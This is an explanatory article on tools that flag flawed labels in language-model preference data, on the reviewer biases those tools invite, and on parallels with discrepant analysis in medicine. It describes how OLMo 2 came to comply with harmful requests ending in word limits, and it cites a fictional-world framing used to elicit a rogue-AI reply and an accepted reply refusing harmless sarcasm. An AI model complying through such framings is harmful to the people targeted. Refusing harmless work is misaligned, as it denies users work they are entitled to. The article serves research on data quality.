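# Who supervises a model when interpretability tools propose its training labels

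## How a model comes to point out errors in its own training data

The later stages of training a large language model depend on labelled examples. A training label is the answer attached to an example, such as the category of a photograph, the right reply to a question, or a mark showing which of two replies is better. Some labels are wrong, and some reward unwanted behaviour. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups looked for such labels with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The tools score the training examples, and developers then delete the examples with the worst scores, change their labels, or send them to a person to check. The procedure is circular because the model that needs correcting, or a related model, helps determine the corrections, and the person who checks them may simply agree.

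Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained its open language model OLMo 2 on data that included a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The data labeled a poem full of derogatory physical description as the accepted reply, and a refusal, which said that mocking anyone's looks is disrespectful, as the rejected one. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri ranked about 378,000 such examples with a tool that reads OLMo 2's internal activity, and this one was among the five most suspect. (Goodfire is a company that researches and sells interpretability tools.) Xiao and Aranguri swapped the two labels, so that the refusal became the accepted reply, and trained the model again.

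The tool's mark on the example is a flag that the example may be flawed. If a person sees the proposed replacement before deciding for themselves, the replacement is a suggested label and the person is a reviewer.

A preference pair is a prompt with one accepted and one rejected reply. Training on it makes the model slightly more likely to write replies like the accepted one and slightly less likely to write replies like the rejected one. A single pair changes almost nothing, but Ai2 (2026) explains in its account of Goodfire's work that the choices in hundreds of thousands of pairs add up to a signal about which behaviours to strengthen and which to suppress. Preference training had an odd effect on OLMo 2. Afterwards, the model still refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it usually complied when the request ended with "no more than 50 words".

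A model, not a person, had preferred the poem. Ai2 generated the replies using a pool of 20 language models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them against a rubric. The highest-scoring reply became the accepted one, and a random pick from the rest became the rejected one. So the flag on the poem marks a conflict between one model's activity and another model's grading.

Reading all 378,000 pairs is impractical. At a minute each, it would take 6,300 hours, or about three years of full-time work, for one stage in the training of one model. Test scores offer little guidance on where to start. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) notes that when a score drops after training on Dolci, Ai2's later preference dataset, the developer has to guess which of some 260,000 pairs caused the drop. Some of the harmful pairs also look harmless at a glance. One Dolci prompt sets up a fictional world without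 real-world ethics and asks a rogue AI character to find a dealer there. The accepted reply plays along, and a hurried reader could approve it as fiction.

### The tools that propose flags

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. Applied to the poem request, it would highlight the words that most pushed the model towards writing the poem or refusing. The method examines the model that produced the output, which may be the one being trained. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that attribution maps often show where the important words or pixels are but not how the model interpreted them. The maps also cover one input at a time, so they are better suited to explaining a flag than to finding the pair.

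Training-data attribution scores whole training examples by how much each contributed to a behaviour. Retraining the model without an example and comparing the results would measure this directly, but it takes too much compute even for small models. Influence functions estimate the contribution from a trained model instead. They calculate how giving the example slightly more weight would shift the model's parameters, and how that shift would change the behaviour. The method therefore needs a model that has already learned from the data, or a stand-in that takes less compute to train. To compare against this family of methods, Xiao and Aranguri trained a small add-on to OLMo 2 on 5% of the pairs and took readings at several points during training. The method has a known bias towards surface resemblance, so when given a single output to explain, it tends to return examples that share its wording.

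As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a direction or small classifier fitted to these activations to detect one property. To build a simple probe, a researcher collects replies that show the property and replies that lack it, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions of this sort for "evil", flattery and the invention of facts, and uses them to flag training examples before training.

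Xiao and Aranguri built their probe from 150 harmful requests, written by xAI's Grok 4, that OLMo 2 refused before preference training and obeyed after it. For every training pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's activations from the accepted reply's and measured how closely the difference pointed in the probe's direction. All these activations came from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved just before preference training began. They therefore detected the error in the poem pair using a version of the model that had not yet learned from that pair.

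Probes are closely related to training-data attribution. Kowal and colleagues show mathematically that simple probe scores roughly approximate an influence calculation for a concept rather than a single output. In their timings, the simplest probe method scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. This difference in speed helps explain why probes appeal to people who need to search a whole dataset.

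A probe finds only the property that somebody thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder finds features before anyone has named them. It is a second network that splits a model's activity into many features, with only a few active at once. A language model usually names each feature afterwards by reading the passages where the feature is strongest. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, ran Dolci through a model saved before preference training and looked for groups of features that separate the accepted replies from the rejected ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used an OpenAI text-embedding model to turn the replies into numerical summaries and applied their autoencoder to those. The embedding model has no part in the training that follows.

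The model whose activity is used to label the data can be even further removed from the model that trains on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) set out to remove medical knowledge from training text. They took features from Google's Gemma 2, had one Claude model describe each feature and another sort the descriptions into medical and non-medical, and used the 600 features that remained to label individual words and word fragments. They then used these "ground-truth" labels, which they acknowledge are noisy, to train a small probe on another network, and used that probe to filter the data for the final models. Machines produced every label, but people defined "medical" and chose the thresholds, mostly by inspection.

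Feature names can be unreliable. For *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), researchers inspected 200 random features of a Gemma 3 model by hand. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. The published description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample. Careful users screen for this. Rathi and Radford discarded descriptions that scored low on an automatic check, and Movva and colleagues kept only features whose descriptions predicted the feature's activity on new examples. A reviewer who sees only the name cannot tell whether anyone did this screening.

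A language model can also propose which examples to flag by reading their text, without access to any model's activations. Rosser and Lee compare such a judge with probes and influence functions in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. It is the natural baseline for testing whether looking inside a model adds anything.

### One pair through the cycle

The poem pair enters the cycle with a similarity score of 0.58, where 1 would mean a perfect match with the probe's direction. That score is high enough to flag the pair, but it doesn't determine what to do next. Xiao and Aranguri tried deletion as well as swapping, and Bhalla and colleagues list three remedies that leave the pair in place: adding a prompt instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model has less reason to adopt it in general; shifting the model's activations during training; and subtracting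 a penalty from the reward. A suggested label is one of several options, and the tool's designer has usually chosen it in advance.

A reviewer would then see the request, the two replies and the proposed swap, and would accept, change or reject the swap. Xiao and Aranguri had no such step in their experiment and swapped up to 30,000 of the top-ranked pairs as a block. Reviewing that many at a minute each would take 500 hours, which is feasible for a company, but a minute leaves little time to think about each pair.

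The edited pair then goes back into the dataset, and preference training restarts from the earlier checkpoint. In this case the retrained model gave 78% fewer harmful replies on the test prompts, as graded by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In a second round, a mistaken swap can distort the next set of flags if the tool reads the newly trained model, and the tool may stop flagging an error that the model has learned. Reading the checkpoint from before preference training avoids this, because that checkpoint was never trained on the edited pairs.

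### Four decisions, and who makes them

The cycle contains four decisions: what counts as an error, which examples to check, what new label to propose, and whether to accept it. The data doesn't settle the first, so someone has to supply the criterion. For example, one of the five pairs ranked lowest by Xiao and Aranguri asks for a sarcastic rant about inconsistencies in a children's television show. The accepted reply refuses, calling sarcasm inappropriate, and the rejected reply writes the critique. A probe for harmful compliance scores this pair as correctly labeled, but a developer worried about needless refusals would call the label an obvious mistake and want it swapped.

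| Work | What counts as an error | Which examples | Proposed change | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, OLMo 2 | Researchers name the behaviour; language models write and grade the cases that define it | Probe ranking | Swap or delete, by a fixed rule | As a block |
| Movva and colleagues | Researchers judge a feature unsafe after reading its description and examples | Strength of the feature | Flip the label | As a block, up to 1,000 pairs |
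| Bhalla and colleagues | A user picks unwanted concepts from a ranked display | Feature groups or other classifiers | The user chooses among several remedies | By concept, not by pair |
| Rathi and Radford | Researchers define "medical"; a language model applies the definition | Classifier score | Hide the text or ignore it in training | By a threshold |

The original labels in these projects also come from different sources. Movva and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two replies and choose one. Visitors tended to vote against refusals, even when the request was toxic. Flipping those labels overrules people, while swapping the OLMo 2 labels overrules GPT-4o. A developer might reasonably ask for stronger evidence before overruling people, although a popular vote on a toxic request isn't very authoritative either.

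None of the four rows has a person judging each pair. Where people do judge, "human in the loop" often covers only the final decision. *DALL* (2026), which describes a data-labelling system, notes that the human's role increasingly consists of validating or correcting labels from a language model. Such a reviewer works on examples that a tool selected, using a criterion that someone else wrote, with an answer already filled in. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that how people enter the process determines whether the result is a real quality signal or "expensive theater". Bhalla and colleagues involve a person much earlier, in choosing the criterion, which gives that person more power. Even there, software ranks the concepts shown and GPT-5-mini describes them, so the person may never consider a concept far down the list.

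### How a reviewer can go wrong

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement. It can affect careful people, and the suggestion can come from a colleague as well as a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says without enough checking. The two often occur together when a screen shows a suggested label, and *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites experimental reports of each among people working with language models. The review screen in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows a model's candidate label but makes the reviewer choose from the full set of options, because clicking "approve" is too easy.

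*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes two mistakes people make when checking AI-generated entries in emission tables: undercorrection, which is accepting a wrong suggestion, and overcorrection, which is rejecting a right one. A reviewer of training labels would undercorrect by approving a swap on a correctly labelled pair. A reviewer who distrusted the tool and kept the mocking poem as the accepted reply would overcorrect, provided that the developer's criterion counts the poem as harmful. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is making either mistake, since someone who approves 95% of suggestions may not be checking them or may have an excellent tool.

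Telling these apart requires a blind label, meaning a label from a person who has not seen the model's suggestion. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a project on hate speech, compares a first human label with the majority vote of three model labels and sends conflicts to a human judge. The judge sees the two competing labels in random order and isn't told which came from a person, but the ruling is still not blind because the judge has seen the models' answer.

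Blind labels can't always show whether an interpretability tool was right to flag an example. Anthropic reports that its method flagged some examples that were not obviously problematic to people and that a language-model judge had missed, including romantic role-play requests that activated the direction for flattery. A person labelling such an example blind would probably call it fine. The tool could be wrong, or the example could affect training in a way that no reader can see, and only retraining can show which is true.

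Different kinds of study bear on different decisions. Statistical theory and simulations deal mainly with the choice of examples and with what a developer can conclude about the unchecked ones. Tests with known errors measure both the choice of examples and the quality of the proposed labels. Retraining experiments test the criterion and the remedy together, since they show whether the edited data produces the behaviour the developer wanted. Randomized experiments with human reviewers isolate acceptance, which most trials of safeguards also target. Audits of real datasets start from examples that a model flagged and record how people judged them.

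## What statistical theory says about checking only what the model flags

An interpretability tool can distort the review of training labels by determining which labels a person checks and by suggesting answers. Hiding the suggestions, or finding a reviewer who never makes a mistake, would keep the suggestions from causing errors, but the reviewer still couldn't correct labels that the tool never showed them.

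### A worked example with 1,000 labels

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 labels in a dataset are wrong. Sixty are random slips, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong reply. The other 40 follow a pattern that the model has learned. For example, if annotators routinely vote against refusals, a model trained on their votes learns to treat such votes as normal. The tool looks for labels that clash with what the model has learned, so it flags 80% of the slips but only 5% of the learned errors. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 correct labels.

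The tool therefore flags 48 slips, 2 learned errors and 45 correct labels. Of these 95 flags, 50 are right. A perfect reviewer accepts those 50, rejects the other 45, and never sees the remaining 905 labels, which still contain 12 slips and 38 errors that the model shares. These 38 are unknown unknowns, which are mistakes that a model makes with high confidence and so does not flag. The review has halved the number of errors, from 100 to 50, but the proportion that the model shares has risen from 40% to 76%.

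This shift occurs because the tool and the labels are wrong on the same examples, not because the tool's detection rate is low. A tool that flagged half of each kind of error would also find 50 errors, but it would leave 30 slips and 20 learned errors, the same mix as before. The actual tool leaves 18 more learned errors than that.

Now suppose the reviewer sees the suggested labels and wrongly accepts 40% of the 45 false flags. This turns 18 correct labels into wrong ones that match the model's predictions. The dataset then has 68 errors, 56 of which match those predictions.

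| Review | Errors left | Errors that agree with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 |
| Perfect reviewer | 50 | 38 |
| Reviewer accepts 40% of false flags | 68 | 56 |
| Reviewer accepts every flag | 95 | 83 |

A reviewer who accepts every proposed label leaves almost as many errors as there were at the start, but the number that agree with the model more than doubles. This is probably worse for training, because random errors partly cancel out, while learned errors all reinforce the model's existing bias. Any further round of flagging then starts from that more biased model.

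The developer sees only the record of the 95 flags. With the perfect reviewer, that record correctly shows that 53% of the flags were right. But it leaves out the errors that the tool missed, so a developer who assumes that the unflagged labels are correct will conclude that the tool found every error, when it found half. With the lenient reviewer, the record shows 68 of the 95 flags accepted, or 72%, so the tool looks better even though the labels are worse than the perfect reviewer would have left them.

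The same tool and the same lenient reviewer can also damage a cleaner dataset. If the 100 errors are spread over 10,000 labels instead of 1,000, the tool still finds 50 of them, but it now raises 495 false flags. The reviewer accepts 198 of those. The dataset ends up with 248 errors, up from 100 before the review, and 236 of them agree with the model.

### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical statisticians argued over the same design in the 1990s. To evaluate a new test for an infection, a laboratory usually has to compare it with an older reference test, which also makes mistakes. The laboratory wants to know the new test's sensitivity, the proportion of infected people who test positive, and its specificity, the proportion of uninfected people who test negative. If the new test detects an infection that the reference test misses, the comparison counts that correct result as a false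 positive.

Discrepant analysis was meant to fix this. The laboratory runs a third test, called the resolver, on the samples where the new test and the reference test disagree, and changes the reference result wherever the resolver contradicts it. It then recalculates the new test's sensitivity and specificity against the revised results. In label review, the tool is the new test, the existing label is the reference result, the reviewer is the resolver, and a flag is a disagreement between the tool and the label.

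The US Food and Drug Administration regulates such tests. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test and the reference disagree on nine people. When those nine cases are checked with a third method that makes no errors, the new test proves right in eight of them, and its revised figures look excellent.

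| Basis of the calculation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True condition of all 220 people | 86.3% | 99.4% |
| Uncorrected reference | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| Reference revised on the nine disagreements | 97.8% | 100% |

The tests agree on 211 people, but both are wrong about seven of them, missing the condition in six and wrongly finding it in one. Nobody retests these seven, so they all count as successes for the new test.

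The revision can only make the new test look better, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even flipping a coin to resolve disagreements would have this effect. In the example, coin flips would settle four or five of the nine disagreements in the new test's favor, raising its agreement with the reference from 96% to about 98%.

In the mid-1990s, researchers were using discrepant analysis to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia. Alula Hadgu argued in *The Lancet* that the method's estimates are biased upwards even when a perfect test resolves the disagreements, and that nobody should use it to evaluate a diagnostic test (*The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, 1996).

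Even a perfect resolver isn't enough to make discrepant analysis reliable. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) gives the revised reference as XZ₁ + X(1 − Z₁)Z₂ + (1 − X)Z₁Z₂. X is the result of the new test, Z₁ that of the original reference and Z₂ that of the resolver, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The expression equals 1 exactly when at least two of the three results are positive, so discrepant analysis is a majority vote in which the test under evaluation has one of the three votes. When a label and a tool agree, their answer stands even if the reviewer would have disagreed, because the reviewer isn't consulted.

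The extra vote creates a correlation even if the three tests err independently. Among infected people, the covariance between the new test and the revised reference is then S(1 − S) × D, where S is the new test's sensitivity and D is the probability that the original reference and the resolver disagree. If the resolver is perfect, D is the rate at which the original reference misses infections.

### When selective retesting is still the better choice

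An uncorrected reference gives biased figures too, so the practical choice is often between two wrong numbers. The bias from leaving the reference uncorrected can be much larger. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test with a true sensitivity of 98% that would appear to be only 67.1% sensitive because of errors in the reference.

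Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, compared selective retesting with uncorrected culture results under realistic conditions for a chlamydia test, with cell culture as the reference. In the version they studied, the laboratory retests only samples that are positive on the new test and negative in culture. Selective retesting gives specificity estimates with a small bias, generally smaller than that of uncorrected culture results. The accuracy of its sensitivity estimates depends critically on whether culture has a specificity of exactly 100% or slightly less.

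Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people have chlamydia and that culture detects 80% of infections. Suppose also that the new test detects 90% of infections, gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected people, and that its errors are independent of culture's.

If culture never gives a false positive, it identifies 400 infected people, and the new test detects 360 of them. The uncorrected sensitivity is 90%, which is correct. Retesting adds 90 infected people whom culture missed, but only ones the new test had already found. This raises the estimate to 450 out of 490, or 91.8%, which is slightly too high.

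If culture gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected people, 95 of them join the 400. The new test correctly returns a negative result for nearly all of the 95, but these results count as missed infections, so the uncorrected sensitivity drops to 72.9%. Retesting raises it to 77.1%, which is still far too low because nobody retests the 95. Also retesting the samples that were positive only in culture would raise it to about 92%. In both scenarios, one-sided retesting moves the specificity estimate from 98.1% to 99.0%, which is correct to one decimal place.

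Hadgu was therefore right that discrepant analysis tends to inflate performance estimates, but the criticism is too sweeping if the only alternative is an uncorrected reference. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the method usually, but not always, overestimates performance, by an amount that depends predictably on the accuracy of the tests involved. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that neither the corrected nor the uncorrected estimate is guaranteed to be less biased, and Subtil and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find discrepant analysis preferable in some scenarios. In the FDA's example, retesting brings the specificity estimate closer to the truth but pushes the sensitivity estimate further from it.

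A developer cleaning a dataset also wants to end up with fewer wrong labels. Checking only the flagged labels can achieve that while giving a false measure of how well it worked. In the 1,000-label example, the perfect reviewer removes 50 real errors, which is an improvement even though the tool's detection rate is unknown. The danger is that the developer will use the review's figures to decide that the remaining labels need no checking, or use the revised labels to test the next version of the tool.

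### Verification bias

The bias in discrepant analysis is a special case of verification bias. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis with an expensive or invasive procedure, so they reserve it for patients who already seem likely to be ill. Sensitivity calculated only from patients who had the procedure is biased, because ill people whom the initial test missed rarely get it. In an early statistical treatment, Begg warned that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias the estimates, and that any adjustment requires assumptions about how cases were selected for verification.

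A simple adjustment is to weight the verified cases. If a hospital verifies everyone with a positive test and a random tenth of those with a negative one, each verified patient with a negative test can be counted as ten. This fails if doctors instead choose the patients who look unwell, because those patients don't represent the rest. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found 48 statistical methods for correcting this kind of bias, and sorted them partly by whether they assume that selection depends only on information the researchers recorded.

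A developer who reviews only flagged labels has one advantage over a hospital, which is that the rule for selecting cases to check is a known threshold on a known score. But unflagged labels have no chance of being reviewed. Weighting the reviewed labels can't correct for this, so the developer can only guess how many of the unflagged labels are wrong.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the cases where two tests disagree, even with a perfect method for deciding which test is right. Such a method can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. The agency advises laboratories to publish the original comparison and report any retests separately. To get unbiased estimates, a laboratory must also retest at least some of the cases where the tests agree. The equivalent in label review is to check a random sample of unflagged examples.

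Retesting a sample of the agreements need not be prohibitively expensive. In a made-up example from Hawkins and colleagues, a laboratory divides 3,000 specimens into four groups by their results on the two tests and retests 200 from each group. These 800 retests estimate sensitivity about as precisely as 1,450 would if the laboratory compared the new test with the resolver on randomly chosen specimens.

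Later reviewers broadly agree with the FDA's warning about discrepant analysis. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe the method as typically not recommended, but want more research on whether retesting a sample of the agreements removes enough of the bias. Laboratories still investigate disagreements, which can be informative. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023), on a test for infected joints, reports the results of such investigations but calculates performance from the unrevised data.

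### Why independent errors matter

The circularity does little harm if the tool's errors are largely independent of the label errors and of the reviewer's errors. Independence here means that, among examples with the same true answer, knowing that the label is wrong doesn't help predict whether the tool is wrong, and neither does knowing that the reviewer is wrong.

The FDA's example badly violates this requirement. The new test misses 7 of the 51 people with the condition, and the reference misses 11. If these misses were independent, both tests would miss the same one or two people (7 × 11 ÷ 51 ≈ 1.5), but in the example they both miss six. If the errors were independent and each test's accuracy stayed the same, the uncorrected sensitivity would be about 78.5%, and retesting the disagreements would give about 89%. The true figure is 86.3%, so retesting would be the better method, whereas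 the overlap in errors makes it the worse one in the FDA's example.

Independence would also reduce the errors remaining in the 1,000-label example from 68 to about 26, and only a minority of those would agree with the model. A tool that flagged 80% of all errors, whatever their origin, would leave 12 slips and 8 learned errors. If the reviewer judged labels without seeing the suggestion and was wrong 5% of the time, regardless of what the tool had flagged, the reviewer would reject 4 of the 80 correct flags and accept about 2 of the 45 false ones.

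Medical tests rarely meet the condition, and Hawkins and colleagues call it "highly questionable" in most cases. Subtil and colleagues say tests may fail together because they have a similar biological basis or because they all struggle with mild cases. Both reasons have close parallels in training data. A model trained on a set of labels shares a basis with them directly, because it learned from them. Goodfire's early checkpoint of OLMo 2 avoided this, but GPT-4o, which graded the replies, had probably learned from much of the same web text, so the two models could still share mistakes.

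The counterpart of a mild case is an ambiguous example, which the annotator, the tool and the reviewer may all get wrong. The reviewer's errors can therefore coincide with the tool's even when the screen hides the tool's suggestion. If the screen shows the suggestion, anchoring increases the overlap.

Dependence can also help. Subtil and colleagues note that two tests may detect different groups of patients, so that one tends to succeed where the other fails. Similarly, a tool that was especially good at finding annotators' habitual errors would do better than an independent one. In the 1,000-label example, such a tool would detect a high proportion of the 40 learned errors, a task for which a tool that relies on the model's own expectations is poorly suited.

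Latent class analysis lets statisticians estimate the accuracy of three imperfect tests without knowing who has the condition, provided that the tests' errors are independent. Three tests with two possible results each produce eight combinations, whose proportions must add up to one, so the data supply seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the proportion of people with the condition. Estimating these uses all seven numbers, which leaves no information to test whether the errors are independent. More complex models allow for dependent errors, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates.

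To apply latent class analysis to label review, a developer would also need the reviewer's verdicts on examples where the tool and the label agree. Reviewing only flagged examples doesn't produce those verdicts, so the records contain no cases in which the tool missed a wrong label. The developer therefore cannot use them to check whether the errors are independent.

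## Simulated annotation loops in which the model chooses and explains the questions

The comparisons from medical testing describe a single round of checking. A developer who retrains the model after each round has a further problem, because the retrained model selects the next examples to check. Between 2017 and 2022, several research groups simulated such loops with small classifiers of images, tables and short texts. In most of these simulations, the reviewer was a program that always gave the right answer, so any harm came from the model's part in the loop rather than human error.

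### One round of explanation-guided annotation

Active learning is a way to save labelling effort. The model starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool. An algorithm picks the example whose label should be most informative, often the one on which the model is least certain. A person labels it, and the model trains again. The person never sees what the model would have answered. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, added the model's answer and its reasons to the screen. Each round of their procedure, CAIPI, has five steps:

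1. The algorithm picks an unlabelled example.
2. The model predicts its label.
3. A feature-attribution tool explains the prediction. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which makes many altered copies of the example (with words removed, for instance), records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The words with the largest weights become the explanation.
4. A person sees the example, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects what is wrong.
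5. The program adds the answer to the training data and retrains the model.

If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label and leaves the explanation alone. The new case is a right prediction for a wrong reason. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies a forum post as atheist, but only because the post contains "edu", a fragment of an email address. The person marks "edu" as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds several copies of the post to the training data, keeping the label but replacing "edu". The model can no longer rely on the fragment to get these copies right.

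The person has more influence here than in ordinary label review, but the tool still limits that influence. In Teso and Kersting's experiments, the reviewer could strike out a word that the explanation highlighted but could not add one that it omitted.

One test used photographs of clothing with a small grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch indicated the label in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images scored 48%. Adding one corrected copy of every training image, with the patch randomized, raised the score to 82%. The researchers corrected every image instead of letting an algorithm choose which ones to correct, so the test measured only the effect of the corrections.

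A reviewer can give the right correction and get back a model that still relies on the wrong feature. Teso and Kersting also used small coloured grids that each satisfied either both of two rules or neither, so the labels couldn't show which rule was intended. When they gave corrections that favoured one rule, a classifier designed to use few features moved towards that rule, but a similar classifier that spread its weight over many features barely changed.

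### The "right for the right reasons" loss

An earlier method puts the person's correction directly into the loss, the number that training tries to minimize. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, defined it as the sum of three terms:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term rewards right answers. For example n and possible label k, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the label in the dataset and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives k. The term is large when the model gives the dataset's label a low probability.

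The second term penalizes the model for relying on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. Aₙⱼ is 1 if part j of example n, such as a pixel, is marked and 0 otherwise, so unmarked parts add nothing to the penalty. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if the value of that part, xₙⱼ, changed slightly. Squaring it makes the penalty positive whether the log probabilities rise or fall.

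The third term is a standard penalty on large parameters, θᵢ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties. Ross and colleagues recommend a λ₁ that makes the first two terms roughly equal in size. If λ₁ is much too high, the right answers hardly affect training and the model does no better than guessing.

The researchers tested the loss on handwritten digits with grey squares in the corners, a design the later clothing test followed. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on test images with random squares, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought the score back to the level for ordinary digits. The researchers knew what to mark because they had added the squares themselves. A developer who doesn't already know about such a clue may miss it, because a held-out sample of the same data contains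 it too.

For that situation, Ross and colleagues proposed training a series of models and letting an expert choose among them. Each new model has a penalty on the features that the earlier ones relied on most. On the digits, the second model avoided the squares. The expert sets the criterion after seeing several candidates, which is easier than specifying it in advance.

Neither method does much to check whether the labels are correct. The first term of the loss trains the model to predict whatever label the dataset contains, and a penalty on bad reasons does not correct a wrong label.

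### Narrative bias

A reviewer who spends an afternoon with CAIPI sees a long series of predictions and explanations and forms an opinion of the model from them. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, pointed out that this series can mislead, and called the gap narrative bias:

narrative bias = (1/T) Σₜ Lₜ(xₜ) − R_T

T is the number of rounds, xₜ is the example shown in round t, and Lₜ(xₜ) is the loss of that round's model on it. R_T is the true risk, meaning the final model's expected loss over all the data. If the examples shown had an average loss of 0.10 and the true risk is 0.30, the narrative bias is −0.20. Loss measures error, so a negative value means that the reviewer saw fewer or smaller mistakes than the model really makes, and the model looks better than it is. (In their experiments, Popordanoska and colleagues used the F1 score, on which 1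 is perfect, instead of the loss. The sign then flips, and a positive value flatters the model.)

A simulation demonstrated the problem on artificial data, with 941 blue points scattered across a square and 100 red points in 25 tight clusters. The classifier began with five labelled points, so it had examples from at most five of the red clusters. In each round, the algorithm chose the point on which the classifier was least certain, and such points lie at the edges of red clusters already found. Inside an undiscovered cluster, the classifier confidently predicts blue, so the algorithm chooses points elsewhere. After 140 rounds, the queries were still crowded around the known clusters, and whole clusters of errors remained undiscovered.

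These errors are unknown unknowns, like the learned errors in the 1,000-label example. Explaining each prediction can't reveal them because the reviewer gets explanations only for the examples shown. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes a "vicious cycle" in which uninformative queries produce a poor model, which then produces more uninformative queries. Choosing points from dense parts of the data wouldn't break the cycle here, because no dense part would lead the algorithm to the missing clusters.

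Narrative bias can make a model look either better or worse than it is. In 12 of the 15 ordinary datasets that Popordanoska and colleagues tested, uncertainty-based queries made the classifier look worse, which makes sense because they show the reviewer the hardest cases. The queries made it look better in all 15 after the researchers planted confident errors by flipping the labels in 10 of 100 clusters and giving those examples 25 times the normal weight. A developer therefore needs to know whether the data contains such errors, but the queries are a poor way to check for them.

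### Letting the reviewer choose the examples

In their remedy, explanatory guided learning, the person chooses the examples. A program trains a small decision tree to imitate the whole model and turns the tree into a set of rules, usually between 5 and 30. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicted death for patients aged roughly 39 to 48 whose level of a liver enzyme was above a certain threshold. A doctor could quickly judge such a rule and then supply a patient case that contradicts it. The rules cover the entire range of the data, including regions where the algorithm would never have chosen an example.

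On the artificial data, guided learning reached an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty-based queries. Its advantage was much less clear on the 15 datasets with planted errors, where it scored higher on seven, the same on three and lower on five.

Guided learning also rarely made the model look better than it was, but the set-up nearly guarantees this because the simulated reviewer supplies an example that the model gets wrong for as long as one is available. The simulation also skips the hard part of the task, which is finding the worst rule. It does this by comparing every rule with the true labels, which a real reviewer doesn't have.

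The main drawback is the reviewer's time, since reading up to 30 rules takes longer than judging one example and the rules change whenever the model retrains. The summary is also imperfect. The trees usually agreed with the model at an F1 score above 0.8, so some of the model's errors may not appear in any rule. Popordanoska and colleagues show theoretically that even an ideal teacher who sees only the summary may end up with a model whose error is as high as 2ρ, where ρ is the largest possible gap between a model and its summary. If ρ is 5%, the final error could be 10%. They suggest using the summaries periodically alongside ordinary queries, and consider the extra effort worthwhile where overestimating a model would do serious harm.

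Preference pairs have no exact equivalent of rules about age and enzyme levels. The closest is probably Bhalla and colleagues' ranked display of concepts, which also summarizes a whole dataset and lets a person decide where to look.

### Showing the example behind a flag

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) presents CINCER, a system that explains why it flags an example, whereas CAIPI explains predictions. CINCER receives labelled examples one at a time and computes a margin for each, which is the probability that the model gives to its own prediction minus the probability that it gives to the existing label. If an image of a digit arrives with the label 1, and the model gives 70% to 7 and 10% to 1, the margin is 0.6. In the experiments, CINCER flagged any example with a margin of 0.2 or more and accepted the rest without review.

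For each flag, CINCER then searches the existing training data for a counter-example, the example whose removal would most increase the probability of the label in question. It estimates this effect with influence functions. CINCER considers only examples whose label matches the model's prediction, so in this case it would show the reviewer an image labelled 7. The reviewer can relabel the new image, the old one, or both.

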